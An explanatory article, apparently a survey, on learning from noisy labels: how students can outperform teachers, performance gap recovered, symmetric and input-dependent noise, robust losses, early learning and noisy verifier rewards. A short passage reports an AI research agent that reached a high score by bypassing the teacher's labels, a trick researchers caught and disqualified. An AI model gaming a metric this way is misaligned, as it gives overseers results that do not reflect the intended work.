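# Learning from noisy labels and students that outperform their teachers

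## What labels, teachers and students are, and what it means to beat the teacher

Learning from noisy labels means training a model on data in which some of the answers, called labels, are wrong. Most real data contain such errors. People who label photographs mix up similar animals, labels collected from web pages repeat the pages' mistakes, and models that label data for other models make errors too. Trained models are often more accurate than the labels they learned from, sometimes by a wide margin, even though a model that fits its training labels perfectly repeats every error in them.

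The simplest setting for this puzzle is classification. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and picks one class from a fixed list. A label is the class attached to an example in the training data, and label noise means errors in those labels. The error rate of a classifier or a set of labels is the share of examples it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

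Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, its internal numbers, in small steps that lower the training loss, which measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, each example contributes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the example's label. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a classifier that answers "cat" has a higher loss on it than one that answers "dog". The loss reaches zero only when the classifier gives every label, right or wrong, a probability of 1. A low training loss therefore shows that the classifier agrees with the labels, but not necessarily that it is accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers test the classifier on held-out examples, which were not used in training and have labels good enough to count as true.

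Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labeled by human annotators. In the noisiest version, about 40% of the labels are wrong. The classifier had already been pretrained, meaning trained at length on a large, general collection of photographs. It was then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set for a particular task. After two passes through the data, its predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels in a sample where 39.4% were wrong. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, because the classifier had fitted 99% of the wrong labels along with the right ones. This 40-pass classifier was still right on 72.1% of new photographs, about 12 percentage points above the accuracy of its training labels. The wrong labels nonetheless did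 a lot of damage, since the same model fine-tuned on clean labels reached 98.4%.

These numbers are compatible because a perfect fit determines a model's answers only on the training inputs, where its accuracy must equal that of the labels. On new inputs, the model can be more or less accurate than the labels. A model can also be more accurate than its labels on the training inputs, but only if it fails to fit some of the wrong labels.

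### Teachers and students

A teacher is the model or procedure that produces the training labels, and a student is the model trained on them. A pseudolabel is a label that a model or rule produces and developers then train on as if it were true. The teacher may be larger or smaller than the student, or an earlier copy of it.

The same terms apply to text. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it answers a question by producing such pieces in sequence. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it to shape how it responds. The training example may be a whole written answer instead of a class. In critique-and-revise, which Anthropic used in its Constitutional AI method, a language model answers a question, criticises its answer against a stated principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten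 answers so that it learns to give such answers directly. Here the teacher is the whole procedure and the student is the model that carried it out, so one could object that training a model on its own outputs adds no information.

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a device that learns to detect an unknown pattern and converges to the best possible detector when it has a teacher. If it learns from its own output instead, it misses that optimum but in any practical case performs almost as well. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count this scheme among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. According to Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, the theory of label noise began with Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They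 proved that if a teacher makes independent random errors on fewer than half of the examples, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels comes close to the truth, given enough examples. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, brought self-labelling to language. To decide whether "plant" meant a living thing or a factory in 7,538 passages, the program started from the roughly 2% that contained the word "life" or "manufacturing", and labelled more passages in repeated rounds. Over twelve ambiguous words, its average accuracy was 96.5%, against 96.1% for a program trained on hand-labelled passages, though the hand-trained program lacked an extra rule that a word tends to keep one sense within a document. In most work of this kind the student was no more capable than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in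 *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used students far more capable than their teachers, with the weak teachers standing in for people who may one day have to supervise models that surpass them. They found that the strong student usually outperformed its weak teacher.

### What to compare a student with

Researchers judge students by at least four standards, and whether a student has done well depends on which one they use. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly all the numbers needed to apply them. The researchers took 9,000 artificial signals of ten shapes, such as a steady increase or a bell curve, and plotted each one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, named the shape in each plot. The researchers then used GPT-4o's answers to train a student that reads the signal itself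 instead of the plot. On 500 new signals, the student was right 93.1% of the time.

| Yardstick | What the comparison shows | Score in this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | Whether training helped | Not measured; guessing gives 10% |
| The accuracy of the training labels | Whether the student is better than its data | 81.7% |
| The teacher on new inputs | Whether the student could replace the teacher | 80.2% |
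| A student trained on true labels | How much the label errors cost | 99.9% |

The student was 11 points more accurate than its labels and 13 points more accurate than its teacher, but 7 points less accurate than it would have been with true labels. It classified 92.4% of the training signals correctly, so it had avoided fitting many of the wrong labels. But GPT-4o repeatedly mistook one group of cubic curves for S-shaped ones, and the student learned the same mistake.

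A student can do better than it did before training without doing better than its training labels, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, trains on labels that are 80% right, and ends at 70%. It has improved by 20 points but is still less accurate than its labels. Now suppose a model that answers 85% correctly trains on labels that are 60% right and ends at 75%. It beats its labels by 15 points, but training has made it worse. This can happen to any student that is already more accurate than its teacher after pretraining. Reporting only the teacher's score and the student's final score would make the second case look like a success.

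The accuracy of the labels can also differ from the accuracy of the teacher, although the two are nearly equal in the signal experiment. In self-training, as Amini and colleagues describe it, a classifier adds pseudolabels to its training set only where it is most confident. A teacher that is right on 70% of all inputs might be right on 90% of the ones it labels with confidence. A student that is right on 80% of all inputs is then more accurate than its teacher but less accurate than the pseudolabels.

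All four yardsticks apply to critique-and-revise. The model before training answers directly, without a critique. The training labels are the rewritten answers. The teacher on new inputs is the full procedure, run on questions outside the training set. The upper reference point is the same model trained on answers known to be good. A student that matched the full procedure would be no better than its teacher, but it could still be much better than it was before training, and it would answer in one step instead of three.

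### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often compress three of these scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. Their set-up has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak teacher, and its predictions on a fresh set of examples become the pseudolabels.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those pseudolabels. This is the strong student.
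3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, as a ceiling.

With all three tested on the same held-out examples,

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the student trained on true labels 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as it would have with true labels, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its teacher. In the signal experiment, PGR is about 0.66.

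PGR can also be negative. *Weak-to-strong* experiments usually test the student on the kind of data the teacher learned from. When the data differ, the student can do worse than its teacher, as it did on 11 of the 19 kinds of artificially corrupted photographs in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025).

PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain. A teacher at 60%, a student at 61.2% and a ceiling of 62% also give a PGR of 0.6, though a user would hardly notice the improvement. PGR also doesn't account for how well the larger model performed before fine-tuning. In the example with scores of 60%, 72% and 80%, if the larger model could already score 75% with just a well-written prompt, fine-tuning on the teacher's labels would have lowered its score by 3 points, but PGR would still be 0.6. A prompted model without this fine-tuning is therefore a useful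 extra baseline, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, includes one.

Their study also shows that a method can reach a high PGR without using the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods with a high PGR. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose that answer without consulting the teacher's labels. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result, which they could do because they were working on problems with known answers. In the situation that Burns and colleagues had in mind, nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones, so nobody could catch the trick this way or compute the ceiling that PGR requires.

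### Where a gain could come from

A student's gain has four possible sources. First, errors in different directions may cancel when the student averages over many labels. Second, the student may be too small, or trained too briefly, to reproduce the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly warns against training a strong student for too long on weak labels. Third, the student may get the right answer from its pretraining where the teacher's is wrong, so the labels need only indicate which task to perform. Fourth, the teacher may use extra computation, for instance to criticize and rewrite its answers, and so produce better answers than the student could have given in one step.

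Several of these can act in the same experiment. The image classifier of Li and colleagues was pretrained and also had tens of thousands of labels to average over, so its 72.1% alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Extra computation by the teacher differs from the other three because it improves the training data. It could therefore help a student outperform its earlier self without outperforming the data.

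## Random and non-random errors in labels

Averaging reduces independent label errors but not errors that everyone shares. Suppose five people label the same photograph as one of two animals, and each independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which happens about 5.8% of the time. With 25 people, the figure falls below 0.1%. But if everyone makes the same mistake on the same fifth of the photographs, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many people take part.

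Most training sets have only one label per example, so the averaging has to happen across examples. If a classifier treats a group of photographs alike, the answer that best fits their labels is the most common label in the group. Whether that answer is right depends on how the errors are distributed. A random error doesn't depend on the input, or depends on it only through the true class. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of input, so more data of that kind repeats it.

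### Symmetric noise

In the simplest model, the one that Angluin and Laird analysed, every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong. With two classes, 0 and 1, let η(x) be the probability that an input x truly belongs to class 1. This can lie between 0 and 1, because a blurred photograph may fit either class. The label 1 can arise in two ways: the true class is 1 and the label is right, or the true class is 0 and the label is wrong. The probability of the label 1 is therefore

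η̃(x) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ.

The best possible classifier answers 1 whenever η(x) is above 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 1/2).

When ρ is below 1/2, the two differences have the same sign. The noise moves every probability towards 1/2 but never past it (at ρ = 0.4, for instance, 0.9 becomes 0.58). The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best one for the true labels.

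Similar algebra applies to error rates. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with a noisy label if exactly one of the two is wrong, so

noisy error rate = R(1 − ρ) + (1 − R)ρ = (1 − 2ρ)R + ρ.

With a noise rate of ρ = 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 0%, 5% and 10% disagree with 20%, 23% and 26% of the labels. The noise leaves their order unchanged, so simply choosing the classifier that best fits the noisy labels works, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. If a perfect classifier is among the candidates, the student can make no errors even though a fifth of its labels were wrong.

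The noise does make good classifiers harder to tell apart. A true gap of 5 points between two classifiers shrinks to 3 points at ρ = 0.2 and to 1 point at ρ = 0.4. The random fluctuation in a measured error rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so seeing a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many. In general, the number needed grows like 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives an explicit version. To choose among N candidate classifiers and come within ε of the best one's error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

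n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

examples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is unavoidable, even for a learner that receives its examples as quantum states. At ρ = 0.45 the factor is 100, and at ρ = 0.49 it is 2,500.

The noise leaves only the cut-off at 1/2 unchanged. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, showed that any other cut-off *t* on η becomes *t* + ρ(1 − 2*t*) on η̃. Suppose a hospital wants to flag every patient with more than a 10% chance of having a disease, but 20% of its training labels are wrong. Every patient then has at least a 20% chance of being labelled as having the disease, so a model that learned those probabilities perfectly would flag everyone. The correct cut-off for the noisy probabilities would be 26%.

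### More than two classes

With K classes, label noise is symmetric if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong classes. The right label can then be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, the right label appears 20% of the time and each wrong one about 9% of the time. The right label stays the most common until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes, when all labels are equally common.

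In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved that certain neural networks reach the lowest possible error rate at any noise level below this limit, without any special treatment of the noise. The proof assumes that the network is consistent, meaning that the average gap between its estimates of the label probabilities and the true probabilities approaches zero as the training set grows. Earlier work had proved consistency for some kinds of network, though networks with more parameters than examples need a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. Priebe and colleagues also trained image classifiers without enforcing consistency, and found that accuracy fell slowly until the noise came close to the limit.

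Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) got worse results in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* when they trained a network from scratch with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, which has the same photographs as CIFAR-10N. After 120 passes through the data, the network scored 93.5% with clean labels, 69.7% with 40% of the labels wrong and 32.6% with 80% wrong. Both noisy scores were about 10 points above the accuracy of the labels, but far below the accuracy the theorem guarantees with unlimited data. A network that has memorised its wrong labels gives each one a probability near 1, so it no longer averages over them.

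### Errors that depend on the true class

Real labellers often miss one class more than they invent it. Let ρ₊ be the share of positives that carry a negative label, and ρ₋ the share of negatives that carry a positive one. The probability of a positive label is then

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊)η(x) + ρ₋(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋.

Setting this equal to 1/2 and solving for η shows where a classifier that fits the noisy labels switches from negative to positive:

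η(x) = (1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this shifted cut-off in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). If the two rates are equal, it stays at 1/2. If radiologists miss 40% of tumours but never report one that isn't there, it moves to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. When 70% of a group of scans show a tumour, only 42% of the group have a positive label, so the classifier predicts "no tumour". More data won't help, because 42% is the correct value of η̃.

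The damage is limited to ambiguous scans. A scan that certainly shows a tumour gets a positive label 60% of the time, so the classifier still gets it right. The worst case is a scan just below the cut-off, where the classifier is wrong 83% of the time instead of 17%. If the radiologists missed 60% of tumours, the cut-off would rise above 1 and the classifier would never report a tumour. The labels would still contain useful information, because positive labels would be more common on scans with tumours than on those without.

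### Correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, developers can correct for the shift. One method from Natarajan and colleagues weights mistakes according to the example's label. In the case where 40% of tumours are missed, mistakes on examples labelled positive get a weight of 0.7, and mistakes on those labelled negative get 0.3. The classifier then predicts "tumour" whenever η̃ is above 0.3, which is equivalent to η being above 0.5.

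Their other method replaces the loss with one whose average over the noisy labels equals the original loss on the true label. Write ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the loss that a prediction would have with a positive and a negative label. In the tumour case, the corrected loss is (ℓ₊ − 0.4ℓ₋)/0.6 for an example with a positive label, and simply ℓ₋ for one with a negative label. A true positive gets a positive label 60% of the time, so its average corrected loss is

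0.6 × (ℓ₊ − 0.4ℓ₋)/0.6 + 0.4 × ℓ₋ = ℓ₊,

just as if every label were right. A true negative always has the right label here, so its loss needs no correction. The price is in the division. In general the denominator is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, and as it approaches zero, small fluctuations in the data produce large ones in the corrected loss.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this correction to many classes. They put the error rates in a matrix T, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of class *i* carries label *j*. "Backward" correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, as in the tumour calculation. "Forward" correction instead uses T to convert the network's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the labels, and compares those with the label in the data. In the tumour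 case, if the network is certain of a tumour, the converted probability of a negative label is 40%, so such a label adds only −log 0.4, or about 0.9, to the loss. Without the correction, the loss would be infinite. Forward correction worked better in their experiments.

Developers rarely know the matrix T. Patrini and colleagues estimated it from "perfect examples", inputs that belong to one class with certainty. If a network trained on the noisy labels gives an unmistakable tumour a 60% chance of a positive label, the method estimates that 60% of tumours are labelled correctly. This works only if such examples exist and the network's probabilities are accurate. Estimating T was the main obstacle to near-perfect results. The method also assumes that the same matrix applies to every input.

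### Errors that depend on the input

People make more mistakes on hard inputs than on easy ones, so the error rate ρ(x) usually varies. If it is the same for both classes at each input, the earlier formula still holds point by point:

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x))(η(x) − 1/2).

The best classifier therefore stays the same if ρ(x) is below 1/2 at every input, as Menon and colleagues proved. Where ρ(x) is above 1/2, the wrong class becomes the most common label. The classifier that best fits the labels is then wrong at those inputs, and more examples only make it more confident.

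Suppose that people sort photographs into dogs and wolves. They call 70% of huskies wolves and make random errors on 20% of the other photographs. Huskies make up a tenth of the photographs. An ideal student, which learns the most common label for each kind of photograph, would do as follows.

| Photographs | Share of the data | Labels wrong | Ideal student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies | 10% | 70% | 100% |
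| All others | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 25% | 10% |

The student is much more accurate than its labels overall, but less accurate than they are on huskies. If people labelled every photograph perfectly except those of huskies, the labels would be wrong on 7% of all photographs and the student on 10%, so averaging would make the student worse than its data. Correction with a single matrix wouldn't help, because the matrix gives every dog the same chance of being labelled a wolf.

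Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extended this analysis to many classes. Their measure, relative signal strength, compares the lead of the best answer in the noisy labels with its lead in the true ones. Suppose an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and its noisy label probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The right class leads by 0.3 instead of 1, so the signal strength is 0.3, and enough data will reveal the right answer. If a wrong class leads, the signal strength is zero. They proved that on such inputs, without further assumptions, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee better results than guessing. Ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy in the worst case, because the labels look the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

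The average error rate is not enough to tell how much label errors will harm learning. An average rate of 10% could mean a 10% chance of error on every input, which is harmless with enough data, or certain error on a tenth of the inputs. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) allowed for all such patterns and proved that no method can then guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate.

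Human errors may often be closer to the harmless case. For the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, Zhu and colleagues estimated that a wrong class is the most likely label for no more than about 4% of the photographs, although about 40% of the labels are wrong. They then trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of features, on top of an unchanged pretrained network, and it scored 95.7%. The 4% estimate is rough because it relies on probabilities that two such classifiers predicted, but the high score fits it well.

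### Simple models and robust losses

The results so far concern whichever of all possible classifiers disagrees with the fewest labels. In practice, training minimises a smooth loss within some family of models, and even mild symmetric noise can then ruin the resulting classifier. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) gives an example with four points in the plane, all truly "positive". One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. A linear model multiplies each coordinate by a weight and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate classifies all four points correctly.

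With noise, some copies of the point at (1, 0) are labeled "negative". Under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the penalty for a wrong answer keeps growing with the model's confidence, so a large weight on the first coordinate produces a very large loss on those copies. Training therefore keeps that weight small and uses the second coordinate to fit the three points near the origin. The point at (γ, 5γ) has more influence on the second coordinate's weight than the two at (γ, −γ), so the model misclassifies those two. Long and Servedio proved that for every loss of this type and every noise rate above zero, some value of γ makes the linear model misclassify half the points. Stopping the training early doesn't prevent this.

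Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, showed that the linear model causes this failure, although many later papers attributed it to the convex loss. On the same data and with the same kind of loss, more flexible models such as decision trees learn the best classifier at any noise level, because they can lower their confidence at one point without changing their answers elsewhere. Large networks also have this flexibility, but it lets them fit individual wrong labels. The four points are also a worst case, and the linear classifier of Zhu and colleagues did well because its pretrained features already separated the classes.

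Another remedy for symmetric noise is a symmetric loss, meaning one whose values for a given prediction always add up to the same constant over all possible labels. Symmetric noise amounts to replacing some labels with a class drawn uniformly at random. For these examples, the expected symmetric loss is the same whatever the model predicts, so they don't affect which model is best, even within a limited family. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, but the mean absolute error (MAE) is. MAE is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the label, so its values over K classes always add up to K − 1.

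Robustness of this kind only means that noise doesn't change the result, which may be bad even without noise. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example in which a symmetric loss called the unhinged loss leads to 50% error on clean data that a linear model could classify without mistakes. Training with MAE can also stall, because the training signal nearly vanishes on examples that the network gets badly wrong.

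Lemire Paquin and colleagues found that any loss can be made symmetric by subtracting its average over all the classes. Applying this to cross-entropy gives a multi-class version of the unhinged loss. They proved that this version is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike, then mixed it with MAE to get a new loss, α-MAE. The table gives the accuracy of their networks on test photographs with true labels. In the last column, the label errors favour classes that resemble the true one.

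| Data and loss | Clean labels | 60% symmetric noise | 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 93.5% | 51.9% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 88.8% | 77.3% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, α-MAE | 92.6% | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 77.3% | 29.0% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MAE | 16.7% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100, α-MAE | 74.0% | 56.4% | 42.0% |

α-MAE helps a great deal against symmetric noise and has little downside. Its value against class-dependent noise depends on the details of training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did slightly worse than cross-entropy in the table, but with a different learning-rate schedule it scored 65.0% to cross-entropy's 49.1%. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N it reached 81.3%, well short of the 95.7% that Zhu and colleagues got from pretrained features and an ordinary loss.

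### When the teacher is a model

All these theories treat label errors as random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this doesn't describe a teacher that is itself a model. Such a teacher is usually a fixed function of the input. If it mislabels a sentence once, it will mislabel that sentence every time, so ρ(x) is either 0 or 1, and taking the majority of five labels for the same sentence won't correct the error.

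In that case, the classifier that best fits the labels is the teacher. A student that can copy the teacher and has enough data would match it exactly, including its errors. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word. A student built on a pretrained representation of whole sentences outperforms the rule. The noise formulas can't explain the difference, because both students learn from the same labels.

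Averaging can still work if the student treats different inputs alike. Suppose a fixed teacher mislabels 20% of the reviews in some group, and the student can't or doesn't distinguish those reviews from the rest. To the student, the errors within the group are effectively random, and the most common label is right. But this depends on what the student can distinguish and on how training uses that ability, and an error rate doesn't measure either. Lang and colleagues base their theorems on how inputs with wrong labels relate to similar inputs with right ones.

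More of the theory applies if the teacher samples its outputs at random. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and developers often have it pick an answer according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The teacher's probabilities then take the place of η̃. If the right answer to a question has probability 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1, the sampled labels are right 60% of the time, but a student that learns to give the most common answer is always right. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.5, that student is always wrong, even though 40% of its labels were right.

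The student is more accurate than its labels only if it gives its most probable answer instead of sampling. Cross-entropy training teaches it the teacher's probabilities, so a student that samples will be right 60% of the time, like its labels. The teacher could make the same gain without a student, by giving its own most probable answer or by taking a majority vote over several samples. A student can therefore be more accurate than its sampled labels without being more accurate than its teacher at its best.

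Taking a majority vote over several samples from a teacher helps only with errors that vary from one sample to the next. If the teacher has an independent 20% chance of error each time it answers a two-choice question, a vote over five samples cuts the error rate to 5.8%. If it always fails on the same fifth of the questions and is always right on the rest, the error rate stays at 20%, and the samples agree on every question, including the ones it gets wrong.

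## Why large networks often learn the pattern before the errors

Averaging over examples works only if the student treats similar examples alike, and a large network doesn't have to. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained ordinary image networks on the data. One network fitted 100% of the training labels but was right on only 9.8% of the test photographs, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. These networks memorised the labels, learning each one separately without any pattern that would help on other examples. Fitting random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones, and common safeguards against overfitting didn't prevent it. When only some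 of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and their test errors rose steadily with the share of random labels.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the experiment shows that what a network is able to fit can't explain why it generalises. It doesn't show that networks generalise badly. The order in which a network fits the pattern and the errors during training is a better explanation of its robustness to wrong labels.

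### How early learning works

Each training step adds up small pushes from the examples. With cross-entropy and two classes, the strength of an example's push is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to that example's label. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, 200 of them mislabelled. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so every photograph pushes with a strength of about 0.5. On features that cats have in common, such as ear shape, 800 photographs push in the right direction and 200 in the wrong one, leaving a net push of about 300. A feature found in only one photograph, such as a stain on the carpet, gets only that photograph's push of about 0.5. The network therefore learns the shared features first, and starts to answer "cat" even for cats labelled "dog".

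Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the 800 correct labels push with strength 0.2 each and the 200 wrong ones with strength 0.8. Each group's total is 160, so the two cancel out and the shared features stop changing. The network can then lower the loss further only by using the peculiarities of individual photographs. Each wrongly labelled photograph now pushes four times as hard as a correctly labelled one, and the network begins to memorise the errors.

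Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that even a linear classifier goes through both phases. Their examples form two compact clouds of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples. The classifier at first becomes more accurate on the wrongly labelled points, but if training continues, it eventually memorises all the wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a similar result for large neural networks. To fit wrong labels, the parameters must move far from their starting values, which takes many more steps. According to Priebe and colleagues, this guarantee covers error rates only up to 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, or less than 3% for ten classes.

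### The image experiments of 2017 to 2020

The classic evidence for early learning comes from older image networks, which were small by today's standards and mostly started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. They also found that the number of images on which a tiny change to the pixels altered the network's answer rose sharply as the network moved from learning the pattern to fitting the errors. This suggests that it was learning exceptions for individual images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation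 without making the network worse on real data.

Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. It first predicted the true class of many wrongly labelled photographs, then switched to the wrong label. To prevent the switch, Liu and colleagues kept a running average *t* of the network's past probabilities for each photograph and added the term

λ log(1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ*t*ₖ)

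to the loss, where *p*ₖ is the current probability of class *k* and λ sets the strength. The sum is close to 1 when the network confidently repeats its earlier answer, which makes the logarithm strongly negative and the loss low. If the network has long been sure that a photograph shows a cat, this term offsets the push from a "dog" label. Accuracy on test photographs rose from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80%. On a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, where an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong, it rose only from 69.1% to 72.9%. Naturally occurring errors probably contain more patterns, and a network that learns an error early will hold on to it under this method.

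Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels and added many random ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, the correct label was barely more common than each wrong one, yet a network classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels for each correct one, the best network reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with 5, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time.

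They then concentrated the errors on particular classes, using MNIST with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong class was almost as frequent as the right one. It made little difference whether the errors were concentrated on digits that look alike. But the errors depended only on the true class, not on the individual image, so no group of images had a wrong label as its most common one.

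This robustness also depended on having many correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each (about 22,000 examples in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (about 510,000 in total). Larger batches, which average more examples in each training step, also helped, as expected if the errors cancel.

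### Wrong answers in supervised fine-tuning

Language models start with much more knowledge, which can make wrong training data more harmful. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on partly incorrect data. With just 10% of the data wrong, the fine-tuned models were much less accurate and less safe than the original GPT-4o, which had been nearly perfect on the same tasks. They became unreliable when less than 50% of the data was correct. Because the comparison is with the original model, the fine-tuned models may still have been more accurate than their training data.

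### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question. A verifier scores them, for instance by comparing them with a reference answer or running tests on code. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Errors can come from the verifier or the reference answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write short programs. For each question, they inverted all the marks with probability *p*. This exactly reverses the push from that group of answers, so the average push shrinks by 1 − 2*p*, the same factor as for random label errors. At a 10% rate, inverting the marks of separate answers or separate tests lowered the best score by about 4 points, compared with about 1 point for inverting all the marks for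 a question.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated this well in mathematics and science, but Llama models did not. In mathematics, Llama's training rewards were nearly the same at every noise level, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. After further pretraining on 52 billion tokens (word pieces) of mathematics and fine-tuning on worked solutions, a small Llama model could learn even with 70% of the answers wrong.

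In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined earlier claims that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. When they removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, so any improvement over the untrained model may not have come from the answers. Five modified training algorithms didn't fix the problem. One of them, a version of forward correction, failed on these question-dependent errors even when given the true error rate.

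Early learning also appears in this setting. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. When half the reference answers were wrong, the model's most common answer at first became more accurate on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled problems. It was soon right on more than 60% of the problems, compared with 50% for the labels. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind accuracy on the correctly labelled ones.

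| Study | Errors | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
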